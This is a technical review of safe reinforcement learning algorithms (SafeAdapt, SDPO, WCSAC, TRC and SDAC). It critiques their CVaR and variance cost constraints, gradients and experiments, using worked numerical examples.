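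The region is a box that allows each parameter to move a certain distance above or below its value in the original policy. To test a box, the algorithm passes intervals through the network in place of single numbers. This gives a lower bound on the total probability that any network in the box assigns to the safe actions. In a state with three safe actions, a total above 75% ensures that the most probable action is safe. If an unsafe action were the most probable, each safe action would have at most the same probability, so the three together could not exceed 75%. The algorithm makes the box as large as it can while every relevant state passes this test. The agent then trains on the new task with PPO, and after each update it moves any parameter that has left the box back to the edge.

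If the labels are right, SafeAdapt guarantees with certainty that an agent that always takes its most probable action never takes an unsafe one on the first task, in any state or episode. The guarantee doesn't cover the new task, where the holes may be elsewhere, or the random actions that PPO takes to explore. SafeAdapt therefore preserves safety that the agent already has but doesn't make learning on the new task safe.

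Anisimov and colleagues tested it on two small grid worlds with ten runs each. In Frozen Lake the agent had to cross a 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole, and in Poisoned Apple it collected good apples on a 5 × 5 grid and avoided poisoned ones. They compared it with unrestricted PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that were important for the first task. The table shows safety on the first task after training on the second:

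| Task and method | Relevant states with a safe choice | Safe episodes | Reward on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, PPO | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, the agent still chose safely in 88% of the relevant states after unrestricted training, but only one episode in ten was safe because its usual route led through an unsafe state. In Poisoned Apple, the states where the agent had forgotten how to act safely were off its route, so running episodes alone would not have revealed them. SafeAdapt kept the agent safe on the first task but did not preserve its performance. In Poisoned Apple, its reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, as it did with unrestricted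 PPO.

On Frozen Lake grids of up to 8 × 8, SafeAdapt remained fully safe on the first task, and its performance on the new task dropped slightly at the largest size. Larger problems are harder partly because the algorithm has to check every relevant state, which rules out continuous states unless someone divides them into a finite grid. The interval bounds also become looser with each network layer, so deeper networks get smaller boxes and have less room to learn. A box that is too small may contain no policy that can do the new task.

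## SDPO and limits on the cost distribution

The theorems on learning without violations limit only the expected cost, except for SafeAdapt's guarantee for a task the agent already knows. An expected-cost limit of 25 allows policy B, whose cost is 200 in one episode out of ten and zero in the others. Zhang and Weng developed Safe Distributional Policy Optimization (SDPO) in 2021 to exclude such policies. It extends IPO, the barrier method for expected costs, to limits on CVaR, variance and other properties of the cost distribution.

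The method is short and flexible, but its gradient and its definition of CVaR have serious flaws, and the original experiments hardly test either.

### The problem and the barrier

Write Y(s₀) for the random cost return of an episode that starts in state s₀. With one or more costs, numbered i, SDPO's problem is

maximise J(π) subject to ρᵢ(Yᵢ) ≤ dᵢ for every i

The function ρ turns the cost distributions into a single number. It has to be (sub)differentiable, which means that it has a slope everywhere, or a range of slopes where it has a kink. Zhang and Weng give four examples:

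| Limit on | Definition of ρ |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | Mean of Y(s₀) |
| Chance of reaching a bad state | The same mean, with an undiscounted cost of 1 for entering a bad state, which ends the episode |
| CVaR | CVaR of Y(s₀) for each start state, averaged over start states |
| Variance | Variance of Y(s₀) for each start state, averaged over start states |

The paper defines CVaR for rewards, where the worst tail contains the lowest rewards and their average must stay above a limit. The same definition works for costs with the signs reversed.

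The condition on ρ does not easily accommodate a limit on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some threshold. The natural estimate of that probability is the share of predicted quantiles above the threshold. This share changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient method no information.

SDPO places IPO's logarithmic barrier on ρ instead of the expected cost:

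maximise (PPO's clipped objective) + Σᵢ (1/ηᵢ) · log( dᵢ − ρᵢ )

The parameter η does the same job as t in IPO, except that each constraint has its own. The policy moves along the gradient

∇(PPO's clipped objective) − Σᵢ [ 1 / ( ηᵢ(dᵢ − ρᵢ) ) ] · ∇ρᵢ

As in IPO, the weight in the bracket grows as ρ approaches the limit.

Like IPO, SDPO needs a safe initial policy. Zhang and Weng argue that one is often easy to find, because a robot can stand still and an investor can hold cash. Otherwise, an expert could supply a policy, or the agent could first train in an imperfect simulator. The requirement is stricter for SDPO than for IPO because SDPO limits the tail of the cost distribution, and a policy with a safe average cost may not have a safe tail.

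### Computing risk from quantiles

SDPO estimates ρ with an implicit quantile network, a critic that can output any quantile. The critic predicts a distribution for each state rather than each state-action pair. Zhang and Weng prefer this version because it is easier to learn and state values are enough to estimate the advantage.

For a cost, the CVaR estimate at a start state is

CVaR ≈ (1/ε) · Σᵢ (τᵢ − τᵢ₋₁) · Ŷ(s₀; τᵢ), with τ₀ = 1 − ε and τ_N = 1

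Suppose ε = 0.1 and the critic predicts costs of 30, 40, 50, 70 and 110 at the levels 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 and 1. Each quantile has a weight of 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, so the estimated CVaR is 60.

The agent draws all N levels from the tail. The experiments used N = 128, and if the levels came from the whole range between 0 and 1, only about 13 would fall in the worst tenth. Drawing from the tail gives a finer estimate of the critic's CVaR without extra computation. It does not make the critic more accurate, because the critic's accuracy depends on how many high-cost episodes the agent has experienced.

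For the variance, the levels cover the whole range from 0 to 1:

Variance ≈ Σᵢ (τᵢ − τᵢ₋₁) · Ŷ(s₀; τᵢ)² − [ Σᵢ (τᵢ − τᵢ₋₁) · Ŷ(s₀; τᵢ) ]²

The slope of this estimate with respect to one quantile is proportional to that quantile's distance from the mean. A variance limit therefore pushes high costs down but also low costs up. If policy B's harmless episodes had a cost of 10 instead of 0, its variance would fall from 3,600 to about 3,250, even though the policy would be strictly worse.

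### One round of training

Each round of SDPO has three steps:

1. The agent runs the current policy and records a batch of episodes.
2. It trains the critics on this batch with quantile regression.
3. It estimates each ρ from the critics and updates the policy along the gradient of the barrier objective.

The algorithm has no recovery step or line search, and it does not test a new policy before running it. If the estimate of ρ exceeds d, the barrier is undefined, as in IPO.

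Because the estimate comes from a neural network, starting with a safe policy is not quite enough. An untrained critic's estimate can put a safe policy outside the limit, or far inside it, regardless of the policy's actual cost. The barrier becomes meaningful only once the critic has learned the initial policy's cost distribution.

### What the gradient through the critic omits

The policy gradient theorem gives ∇ρ when the limit is on expected cost. The theorem covers only expectations, so SDPO needs another way to compute the gradient for CVaR and variance.

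Zhang and Weng feed the policy network's output into the critic. The predicted quantiles, and any ρ computed from them, then depend on the policy's parameters. Standard software can differentiate ρ through both networks while holding the critic's parameters fixed.

The paper calls the result the exact gradient. It is exact for the joined network, but the critic learned from episodes of the old policy. At best, the critic predicts what happens if the agent changes its behaviour in the start state and then follows the old policy, whereas a real update changes the behaviour in every state.

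For example, a robot might start each episode in an empty corridor and later reach a junction, where it takes a shortcut with probability 0.1, at a cost of 200, and otherwise goes round at no cost. The robot has the same cost distribution as policy B, with a CVaR of 100 at ε = 0.2. Reducing the shortcut's probability to 0.09 would lower the CVaR to 90, so the true slope of the CVaR with respect to that probability is 1,000.

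However, nothing the robot does in the corridor affects the cost. A perfectly trained critic predicts the same distribution whatever the policy network outputs in the start state, so the gradient through the critic is zero and the CVaR limit has no influence on the only decision that matters.

Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024), in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, derived the full gradient of a cost distribution. Let

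g(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) · (distribution of Z(s, a))

be the change in the distribution when only the action probabilities in state s change. The gradient of the distribution from the start state is then

E[ g(s₀) + g(s₁) + g(s₂) + … ]

where each later term first has to be discounted and shifted by the costs the agent has already incurred. SDPO's gradient can capture at most the first term. In the corridor example that term is zero, and the junction contributes the whole gradient.

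Even the first term may be unreliable if the critic receives the policy network's output, such as the mean of the action distribution. Each policy produces only one output per state, so data from that policy cannot show how the cost would change with a different output. The critic has to infer this from earlier policies and similar states.

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes SDPO as averaging the risk over states in the training data. These may include later states as well as start states, which leaves some room for a different implementation. The gradient would then reach the junction, but it would account only for the risk of the remaining cost, while whether an episode ends up in the tail also depends on the cost so far.

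A correct gradient was available before SDPO. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) gives a formula that an agent can estimate from samples, for a class of risk measures that includes CVaR. Written for recorded episodes, the gradient of CVaR is

∇CVaR = (1/ε) · E[ max(0, C − VaR) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

This makes all the actions in a costly episode less likely, in proportion to how far its cost C exceeds the VaR. It gives the correct slope of 1,000 for the robot at the junction, but it is noisy because only about three episodes contribute when ε = 0.1 and the batch has 30 episodes.

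Yu and colleagues reduce the noise by using a distributional critic in every term of their formula. They tested the method on a 3 × 3 grid with a short route beside a cliff and a longer, safe one. With ε = 0.1, the agent learned the safe route and needed far fewer samples than a method that estimates the gradient from episodes alone.

They also proved that a version for finite tasks converges to a point where the gradient of CVaR is zero. The proof does not cover constraints, and the error bound is very loose. For costs between 0 and 100, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 in the best achievable CVaR takes about 100 million support points for each distribution.

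### The average of CVaRs and the CVaR of all episodes

SDPO computes a CVaR for each start state and averages the results. Suppose half the episodes start in an empty room and always cost 0, and the other half start in a crowded room and always cost 10. At ε = 0.5, the two CVaRs are 0 and 10, so SDPO's value is 5. But the worst half of all episodes costs 10, so the true CVaR is 10. With a limit of 6, SDPO would accept this policy even though its true CVaR exceeds the limit.

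Zhang and Weng claim the opposite, that their definition is "more conservative and in that sense, safer". They reason that CVaR is convex, so the average of several CVaRs is at least the CVaR of the average. This is true, but the average inside that last CVaR is a new random quantity, the sum of the costs from different start states divided by the number of states. In the example, it is always 5, though a single robot never has an episode that costs 5. It would matter to someone who owns one robot in each room and cares only about their average cost.

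Wang and Wu (2022) explain in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions* that averaging two random losses is diversification, which reduces variability, while mixing two distributions means choosing one of them at random, which increases variability. A random start state determines which cost distribution applies to an episode, so a limit on all episodes has to use the mixture.

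For the mixture, SDPO's value can never exceed the true CVaR. SDPO's value is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes from each start state, which together make up a tenth of all episodes. The true CVaR is the average cost of the worst tenth of all episodes, which is at least as high as the average for any other tenth. The two values are equal only if the worst tenth overall is made up of the worst tenth from each start state.

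The gap can be large. For costs that are never negative, SDPO's value is at least the mean, while the true CVaR can be as high as the mean divided by ε. At ε = 0.1 it can therefore be ten times SDPO's value. Policy B reaches this extreme if the costly episodes depend entirely on the start state:

| Cause of the costly episodes | SDPO's value at ε = 0.1 | CVaR of all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Every start state has a 10% chance of a cost of 200 | 200 | 200 |
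| One start state in ten always leads to a cost of 200 | 20 | 200 |

In the second case, SDPO's value is 20 for every ε, so the CVaR limit becomes a limit on expected cost, and the policy meets a limit of 25 however small a tail the user chooses. In Safety Gym, cost probably depends partly on the start state because the layouts are random, although chance during the episode also matters.

The paper's argument about variance has the same flaw. The variance over all episodes is the average variance within each start state plus the variance of the means across start states. SDPO keeps only the first term. In the example of the empty and crowded rooms, SDPO's variance is therefore 0, while the true variance is 25.

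Both errors are easy to correct. The agent can draw quantile levels from the whole range for every start state in the batch, pool the predictions, and compute the CVaR or variance of the pool. The pool represents the mixture, and its CVaR is still (sub)differentiable.

Some evidence suggests that the error matters in practice. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (2023) introduces WCSAC, a different algorithm that relies on the same kind of average. In tests by Kim and colleagues, WCSAC earned the highest rewards on Safety Gymnasium tasks but exceeded the cost limits. They suggested that this happened because the average of per-state risks is lower than the true risk. They did not run WCSAC with a corrected estimate, so other differences between the algorithms could also have contributed.

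### Averaging over next states

A similar confusion appears in the equation that relates SDPO's state distributions to the distribution after a particular action:

Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ Z(s′) ], with the average taken over next states s′

Read literally, the equation averages the random returns of the possible next states. Suppose an action has zero cost and leads to a state with a remaining cost of 0 with probability 0.9, or 200 with probability 0.1. Without discounting, the equation gives a cost of 20 with certainty, which turns policy B's cost distribution into policy A's. The correct distributional Bellman equation mixes the next states' distributions, so it keeps both outcomes.

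The mistake probably did not affect the experiments. SDPO's algorithm builds each training target from the recorded next state. In the example, 90% of the targets are 0 and 10% are 200, so quantile regression learns both. The advantage estimate needs only expected values, for which the equation is correct. But a program that followed the equation and averaged the next states' quantiles before building the targets would remove the spread that a distributional critic should learn.

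### A bound on lost reward

SDPO's only theorem concerns the bias of the barrier. If the agent finds the best policy for the barrier objective, its loss compared with the best safe policy is at most

Σᵢ 1/ηᵢ

measured in PPO's surrogate objective. The bound has the same form as IPO's. Zhang and Weng noticed that the IPO proof relies on convexity without mentioning it. They replaced this with an explicit assumption, that the solution is the only point where the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero. They consider the assumption reasonable if PPO's clipping range is small enough, but offer no proof, and a neural network policy could easily have many such points.

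For the settings in the experiments, the bound is small:

| Experiment | η | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random CMDPs | 20 | 0.05 |
| Safety Gym, one constraint | 30 | 0.033 |
| Safety Gym, two constraints | 40 and 60 | 0.042 |
| Stock trading | 60 | 0.017 |

None of these numbers bounds violations during training. The theorem compares two optimal solutions and does not cover the policies the agent runs while learning. A table in the paper nevertheless lists safe learning among SDPO's guarantees. The barrier would keep an agent within the limit if the agent knew ρ exactly and took small enough steps, but SDPO does neither.

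An error in the critic can hide a violation, as a noisy cost estimate can in IPO. If the limit is 25 and the true CVaR has risen to 30, but the critic still predicts 20, the agent keeps pursuing reward as if it had a margin of 5.

### CVaR and variance limits in random tasks

Zhang and Weng first tested SDPO on randomly generated CMDPs with 1,000 states and 10 actions. Each action could lead to seven next states, with random probabilities, and each state-action pair had a fixed reward between 0 and 1. Episodes lasted 100 steps.

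In one experiment, the CVaR of the return at ε = 0.1 had to be at least 51. With γ = 0.99, the highest conceivable return is about 63, so the worst tenth of episodes had to average at least about 80% of the maximum. In another experiment, the variance of the return could be at most 2.

The baselines were unconstrained PPO and two Lagrangian methods, one for each kind of limit. PPO received the most reward. SDPO and the Lagrangian methods received slightly less but converged to the required CVaR or variance, and SDPO converged faster. Zhang and Weng also ran each final policy from the CVaR experiment for 1,000 episodes. PPO had the highest average return but also the lowest individual returns, while SDPO and the Lagrangian method had much better tails.

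This is the paper's most direct evidence that SDPO can control the tail of the cost distribution. It is weaker evidence of why SDPO was faster, because SDPO had a critic, unlike the Lagrangian baselines. A critic reduces noise in the policy gradient whether or not it predicts a whole distribution.

The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because both limits applied to the reward that the agent was already maximising. An agent that raises its return in every episode also raises the CVaR. A limit on a separate cost can conflict with the reward much more sharply.

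It is also unclear how safe the initial policies were. Zhang and Weng state that all agents began with policies that met the constraints. In these tasks, a random policy has an average return of about 32, so a policy with a CVaR of 51 must already be quite good. The paper does not explain where that policy came from.

### Safety Gym with one and two constraints

The largest experiment covered all 18 Safety Gym tasks, with ten runs each and a limit of 25 on the expected cost. Because the limit applied to the mean, the ordinary policy gradient theorem was sufficient and SDPO's CVaR estimate was not used. The experiment therefore tests whether the distributional critic speeds up learning, but not whether it helps limit the tail of the cost distribution.

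SDPO, IPO and PCPO all converged to the cost limit, while CPO often exceeded it, especially with the car robot. Zhang and Weng observed that CPO's recovery step failed to reduce the cost. In every environment, SDPO earned more reward than IPO, learned faster, or both. Since the two methods used the same barrier and η, SDPO's better critic is a plausible explanation for the difference. IPO's good results here warrant more caution, because it had more cost regret than CPO in the later C-TRPO benchmark.

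The published curves are averages over runs, so they cannot show that every policy was safe. If five runs have a cost of 20 and the other five have a cost of 30, the average is on the limit of 25 while half the runs violate it. Each run's cost is also an average over episodes, which hides the tail of the cost distribution. To support a claim of safe learning, the paper would have to report how often individual runs exceeded the limit and by how much.

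A further experiment imposed two limits at once on the point robot. The average cost of touching fragile vases had to stay at or below 10 per episode. Entering a hazard ended the episode, and the probability of entering one had to stay at or below 0.1. Over five runs, unconstrained PPO reached many more goals but broke both limits. SDPO and IPO both learned to avoid the hazards, and SDPO met the vase limit sooner than IPO.

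Zhang and Weng credit the distributional critic for the faster result. But SDPO used η = 40 for the vases and IPO used 60, which gave SDPO a barrier 1.5 times as strong at the same margin, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the critic from that of the barrier. Both limits were again on expected values, since the probability of entering a hazard is the mean of a cost that is either 0 or 1.

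### Stock trading and later tests

The last experiment used 2019 prices for nine large US companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Goldman Sachs. Each day, the agent divided its money between these stocks and cash. Its reward was the logarithm of the growth in its wealth, and the CVaR of the total reward had to be at least 0, so that the worst outcomes would not lose money on average. The agent started with only cash and trained on the previous 15 days of prices as the year went on.

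Over ten runs, SDPO made a profit with each of the three tail fractions ε (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). A smaller ε, which is a stricter limit, led to less profit. PPO had losses at some points and ended the year behind all three versions of SDPO.

These results are weak evidence about real trading. In the simulation, an agent could rearrange its whole portfolio every day without trading costs or any effect on prices. The experiment also covered only one year and nine stocks.

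The tail estimates are doubtful too. Fifteen days of prices contain very little information about an outcome with a probability of 1%, so the critic has to extrapolate. Zhang and Weng plotted only the average of the CVaR curves for the three tail fractions because the curves looked similar, so readers can't check whether the strictest limit held.

SDPO seems most suited to putting a CVaR or variance limit on a separate cost, but none of the original experiments did this. Kim and colleagues later tested SDPO with CVaR limits of this kind at ε = 0.25, as one of five baselines for their own method, with five runs per task. The tasks were four Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks and walking tasks for two robots, which had to keep their balance, height and step timing within limits.

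On every task, their own method earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the cost limits, so SDPO either earned less or exceeded a limit. The comparison doesn't show which of SDPO's weaknesses was responsible. The training curves show the average cost per step, so they don't measure the tail of the cost distribution directly.

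## Trust regions for tail cost in TRC, SDAC and DCPO

SDPO limits the tail of the cost distribution but does not predict how an update will change it. CPO uses data from the current policy to predict how an update will change the expected cost. Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk (TRC) extends this prediction to CVaR. It treats the cost return as Gaussian, so CVaR depends only on the mean and standard deviation.

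### The Gaussian formula for CVaR

If the cost return has a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

CVaR(ε) = m + kσ, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(ε))/ε

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. For ε = 0.1, k is about 1.75, so a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 give a CVaR of about 37.5. The table adds policy B from the earlier examples, which costs 200 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest, and therefore has a standard deviation of 60:

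| ε | k | Mean 20, σ = 10 | Policy B, formula | Policy B, true CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 28 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 33 | 96 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 37.5 | 125 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 47 | 180 | 200 |

For policy B, the formula gives values that are too high for large tail fractions and too low for small ones. Policy B would pass a CVaR limit of 150 at ε = 0.1.

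*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) used a Gaussian critic because its CVaR formula takes little computation, which matters when an agent needs a CVaR for every recorded step. The paper describes the Gaussian's lack of a heavy tail as a limitation, but an acceptable one, because a collision sets a lower bound on the reward. However, bounded costs are not enough to make the formula accurate. Policy B's cost never exceeds 200, and the formula still underestimates its CVaR by 75.

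For any cost distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the CVaR is at most m + σ√((1 − ε)/ε), which is m + 3σ at ε = 0.1. Policy B reaches this maximum. Multiplying σ by √((1 − ε)/ε) would therefore be safe for any distribution. TRC uses the smaller Gaussian factor, which permits more reward but can miss rare episodes with very high cost.

### WCSAC: a Gaussian tail with a multiplier

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, used the formula in a Lagrangian method. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) is off-policy, which means that it stores past steps in a replay buffer and can learn from each of them many times. One network predicts the mean cost that follows an action, and another predicts its variance. The policy then maximises

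Q(s, a) − λ·CVaR(s, a)

plus a bonus for randomness that encourages exploration. The multiplier λ responds to the predicted CVaR instead of the expected cost.

A two-step task illustrates why Yang and colleagues wanted a limit on the tail. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay still at no cost. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 has an expected cost of 1.8, within a limit of 1.95, but 81% of its episodes have a cost of 2. The Gaussian formula at ε = 0.1 gives this policy a CVaR of about 2.5, which is enough to reject it, although no episode can have a cost above 2.

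In their main experiment, a point robot had to reach a goal past a single hazard, with a limit of 15. They trained each method three times and ran every final policy for 100 episodes. The CVaR here is the measured average of the worst tenth of episodes:

| Method | Mean cost | CVaR at ε = 0.1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
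| Soft actor-critic with a Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The ordinary Lagrangian method kept its mean cost within the limit, but almost all of that cost came from the worst tenth of episodes, as with policy B. Only WCSAC with ε = 0.1 brought the CVaR of that tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return of the six methods.

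The later journal version, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, tested the Gaussian assumption in a game where a spy gathers information on a series of missions and leaves traces, which count as costs. Spies who have learned too little after five missions retire early, so total costs fall into two clusters. With a CVaR limit of 15 at ε = 0.1, the Gaussian version of WCSAC exceeded the limit, while a version with an implicit quantile network met it. The Gaussian version was safe in this game only for ε of about 0.7 or more.

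Even with a better critic, WCSAC updates the multiplier from the predicted CVaR at states drawn from the replay buffer, although the limit is meant for whole episodes. At a state late in an episode, the critic predicts only the cost still to come. The journal paper defends this update for very long episodes or strong discounting, where every state resembles a start state. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* avoids the problem by updating the multiplier from the measured CVaR of finished episodes. It had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 Safety Gymnasium tasks.

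### TRC: predicting the tail of an untried policy

A multiplier responds to tail risk that is already too high. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) aims to check a new policy's CVaR before running it. With the Gaussian formula, this requires predicting only the mean cost, J_C, and the mean squared cost, J_S = E[C²], which together give the variance, J_S − J_C².

CPO's surrogate L_C already predicts the mean. For the mean square, write S(s) for the expected squared cost return from state s. Squaring c + γC′, where C′ is the cost return from the next state, gives

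S(s) = E[ c² + 2γ·c·V_C(s′) + γ²·S(s′) ]

Suppose a step costs 5, γ is 0.9, and the cost that follows is policy B's, with a mean of 20 and a mean square of 4,000. The three terms are 25, 180 and 3,240, so the mean square of the total cost is 3,445. Its mean is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23, so the variance is 3,445 − 529 = 2,916 and the standard deviation is 54.

Each step into the future now brings a factor of γ² instead of γ. The surrogate for the mean square therefore weights the state at step t by γ²ᵗ:

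L_S(π′) = J_S(π) + [1/(1−γ²)] · E[ A_S(s, a) ]

Here the actions come from the new policy, the states come from the old one, and A_S(s, a) measures how much action a raises the expected squared cost from state s.

Both surrogates have errors, and each error is at most a constant times D, the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. The variance is largest when the mean square is as high as its bound allows and the mean is as low as its bound allows. Kim and Oh combined these worst cases into

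CVaR(π′) ≤ L_C + k√(L_S − L_C²) + (constant)·D

The constant contains the new policy's standard deviation in a denominator, so the bound is very weak for policies whose cost hardly varies. As in CPO, keeping the last term would permit only tiny steps. TRC drops it and solves

maximise the reward surrogate subject to L_C + k√(L_S − L_C²) ≤ d and average KL ≤ δ

The agent solves for the policy update as in CPO, using the gradient of the predicted CVaR in place of g_C. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, the agent takes a recovery step that lowers only the predicted CVaR.

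TRC also avoids one of SDPO's errors by averaging the mean and the mean square over all start states before computing the variance, so differences between start states count towards the risk. In the earlier example of the empty and crowded rooms, TRC gives the correct variance of 25, whereas SDPO gives 0.

### The missing cost so far

TRC's surrogate for the mean square has a flaw that CPO's surrogate does not. Squaring a sum produces a product of earlier and later costs, so the effect of a late action on C² depends on the cost the agent has already incurred. A_S misses this dependence because it includes only the cost from the current state onwards.

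Suppose a robot always pays a cost of 10 at the first step. At the second step it takes a shortcut with probability 0.1, which costs another 10. Without discounting, the mean cost is 11, the standard deviation is 3 and the Gaussian CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 16.3. The table shows what happens if an update raises the shortcut's probability to 0.11:

| | Before | After, predicted | After, true |
|---|---|---|---|
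| Mean cost | 11 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Mean square | 130 | 131 | 133 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gaussian CVaR | 16.3 | 16.0 | 16.6 |

The surrogate predicts that taking the costly shortcut more often will make the robot safer. This happens because variance is the mean of the squared cost minus the square of the mean cost. The surrogate captures the full rise in the square of the mean, but only a third of the rise in the mean of the squares.

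The theorem behind TRC allows for this error in the constant that multiplies D, but the practical algorithm drops that term. In CPO, dropping the corresponding term is reasonable for small steps, because the surrogate's error shrinks faster than the predicted change. TRC's error shrinks only as fast as the predicted change, so a smaller trust region does not help. The flaw matters least when an episode contains at most one short burst of cost, since the agent then has little earlier cost to account for.

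### TRC in simulation and on a real robot

Kim and Oh tested TRC on Safety Gym's goal task with three robots, using ε = 0.125 and a limit of 0.025 on the average cost per step. The cost rose smoothly as the robot approached a hazard. Doggo started with a trained walking controller and only had to learn where to go. The score is the return divided by one plus the number of steps inside hazards. The CVaR refers to the share of steps inside hazards, and each cell averages five runs:

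| Method | Point: score / CVaR | Car: score / CVaR | Doggo: score / CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9 / 0.017 | 15.6 / 0.016 | 11.1 / 0.019 |
| CPO | 8.3 / 0.058 | 12.9 / 0.041 | 6.0 / 0.056 |
| WCSAC | −0.2 / 0.167 | 5.6 / 0.067 | 10.5 / 0.009 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.1 / 0.060 | 4.2 / 0.102 | not reported |

TRC was the only method with a CVaR below 0.025 for all three robots. To make the comparison fairer, Kim and Oh ran CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with three limits on expected cost and reported the best result. However, they calculated the CVaR values from the mean and variance with the Gaussian formula, so the table cannot show whether the cost distribution had a heavier tail than a Gaussian, which is the main risk of the method.

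They also trained agents in a simulator to steer a Jackal, a wheeled robot, around obstacles, then ran them on the real robot without further training. CPO hit an obstacle in four of ten episodes. TRC and WCSAC hit none, but WCSAC's average return was negative. Ten episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

According to the paper, TRC performed 1.93 times as well as the second-best method on average. The ratio was 3.91 on the real robot and averaged 1.27 on the three simulated robots, so the real robot accounts for much of the overall figure.

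Kim and Oh attribute WCSAC's low scores to its multiplier, which rises quickly after early violations and then makes the policy too cautious. Lagrangian methods commonly have this weakness, and constraining tail cost instead of expected cost does not remove it.

### Reusing old data

TRC needs a fresh batch of episodes for every update. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, changed the surrogates so that the agent could also use its replay buffer. With π_b for the older policy that recorded a step, the surrogate for the mean becomes

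J_C(π) + [1/(1−γ)] · E[ (π′(a|s)/π_b(a|s)) · A_C(s, a) ], with states and actions from the buffer

The ratio corrects for the older policy's choice of actions. The advantage A_C is still that of the current policy, and J_C(π) is computed from the newest data only. The surrogate for the mean square changes in the same way. The ratio does not correct for which states the older policy visited, so the prediction gets worse as the current policy moves away from the policies that filled the buffer.

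The trust region shrinks to compensate. It requires

KL(π, π′) + √( KL(π_b, π) · KL(π, π′) ) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.001, the new policy's KL divergence from the current policy can be up to 0.001 if the buffer matches the current policy. This limit falls to 0.00038 if the current policy's divergence from the buffer is 0.001, and to 0.00008 if that divergence is 0.01.

The paper also bounds the surrogate's error, but the proof omits the cost so far. It treats the new policy's expected future cost as equal to the old policy's. In the shortcut example with γ = 0.9, the bound on the error in the mean square is 0.4, but the actual error is 1.8.

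In an ablation, omitting the correction and treating old data as if it were fresh led to more violations. Batch size had the largest effect of the replay settings. Raising it from 2,000 to 10,000 steps cut violations over training from about 85,000 to 28,000 and lowered the return from 17.1 to 14.6.

Over five runs per task, off-policy TRC had higher scores and fewer violations than TRC, CPO, WCSAC and another CVaR method on Safety Gym's goal tasks. It also beat TRC and CPO on two running tasks. A version with ε = 1, which limits only the expected cost, scored about as well, so much of the gain in score comes from reusing data. Limiting the CVaR instead led to fewer violations on three of the five tasks and a similar number on the other two.

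### SDAC: longer targets for a distributional critic

*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) introduced safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), which keeps the off-policy surrogates and replaces the cost critics with a quantile critic. An ordinary quantile critic learns from one-step targets that include its own predictions, so errors in those predictions bias its training. Targets made of recorded costs over many steps avoid this bias but are noisier.

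SDAC mixes targets of every length. It works backwards from the end of a recorded episode, and at each step it does the following:

1. It multiplies the target distribution of the next step by γ and adds the current cost.
2. It builds a one-step target from the critic's prediction for the next state.
3. It merges the two sets of values, with weight b for the longer target and 1 − b for the one-step target.
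4. It sorts the merged values, adds up their weights and reads off a fixed number of quantiles.

For example, suppose the current cost is 5, γ = 0.9 and b = 0.5. If the longer target at the next step is 0, 0, 0 and 200, it becomes 5, 5, 5 and 185 at the current step. If the critic predicts 0, 0, 10 and 30 for the next step, the one-step target is 5, 5, 14 and 32. The merged distribution has eight equally likely values. Storing only four quantiles of it would give 5, 5, 5 and 32, which loses the outcome of 185. SDAC therefore stores more quantiles for the targets than the critic has. When an older policy collected the data, the weight of the longer target also includes the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities.

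Kim and colleagues proved that repeated updates of this kind converge to the true distribution if the number of quantiles is unlimited. In a test with two states, the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true distributions after 25 rounds was 2.8 with b = 0, 0.9 with b = 0.9, and 1.1 with b = 1, where noise slowed learning. On Safety Gym's point goal task, a larger b led to fewer violations but lower scores.

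### What SDAC does with the distribution

SDAC could read CVaR directly from its quantiles, but it uses them only to compute a mean and a mean square:

J_C ≈ average of the quantiles, and J_S ≈ average of their squares

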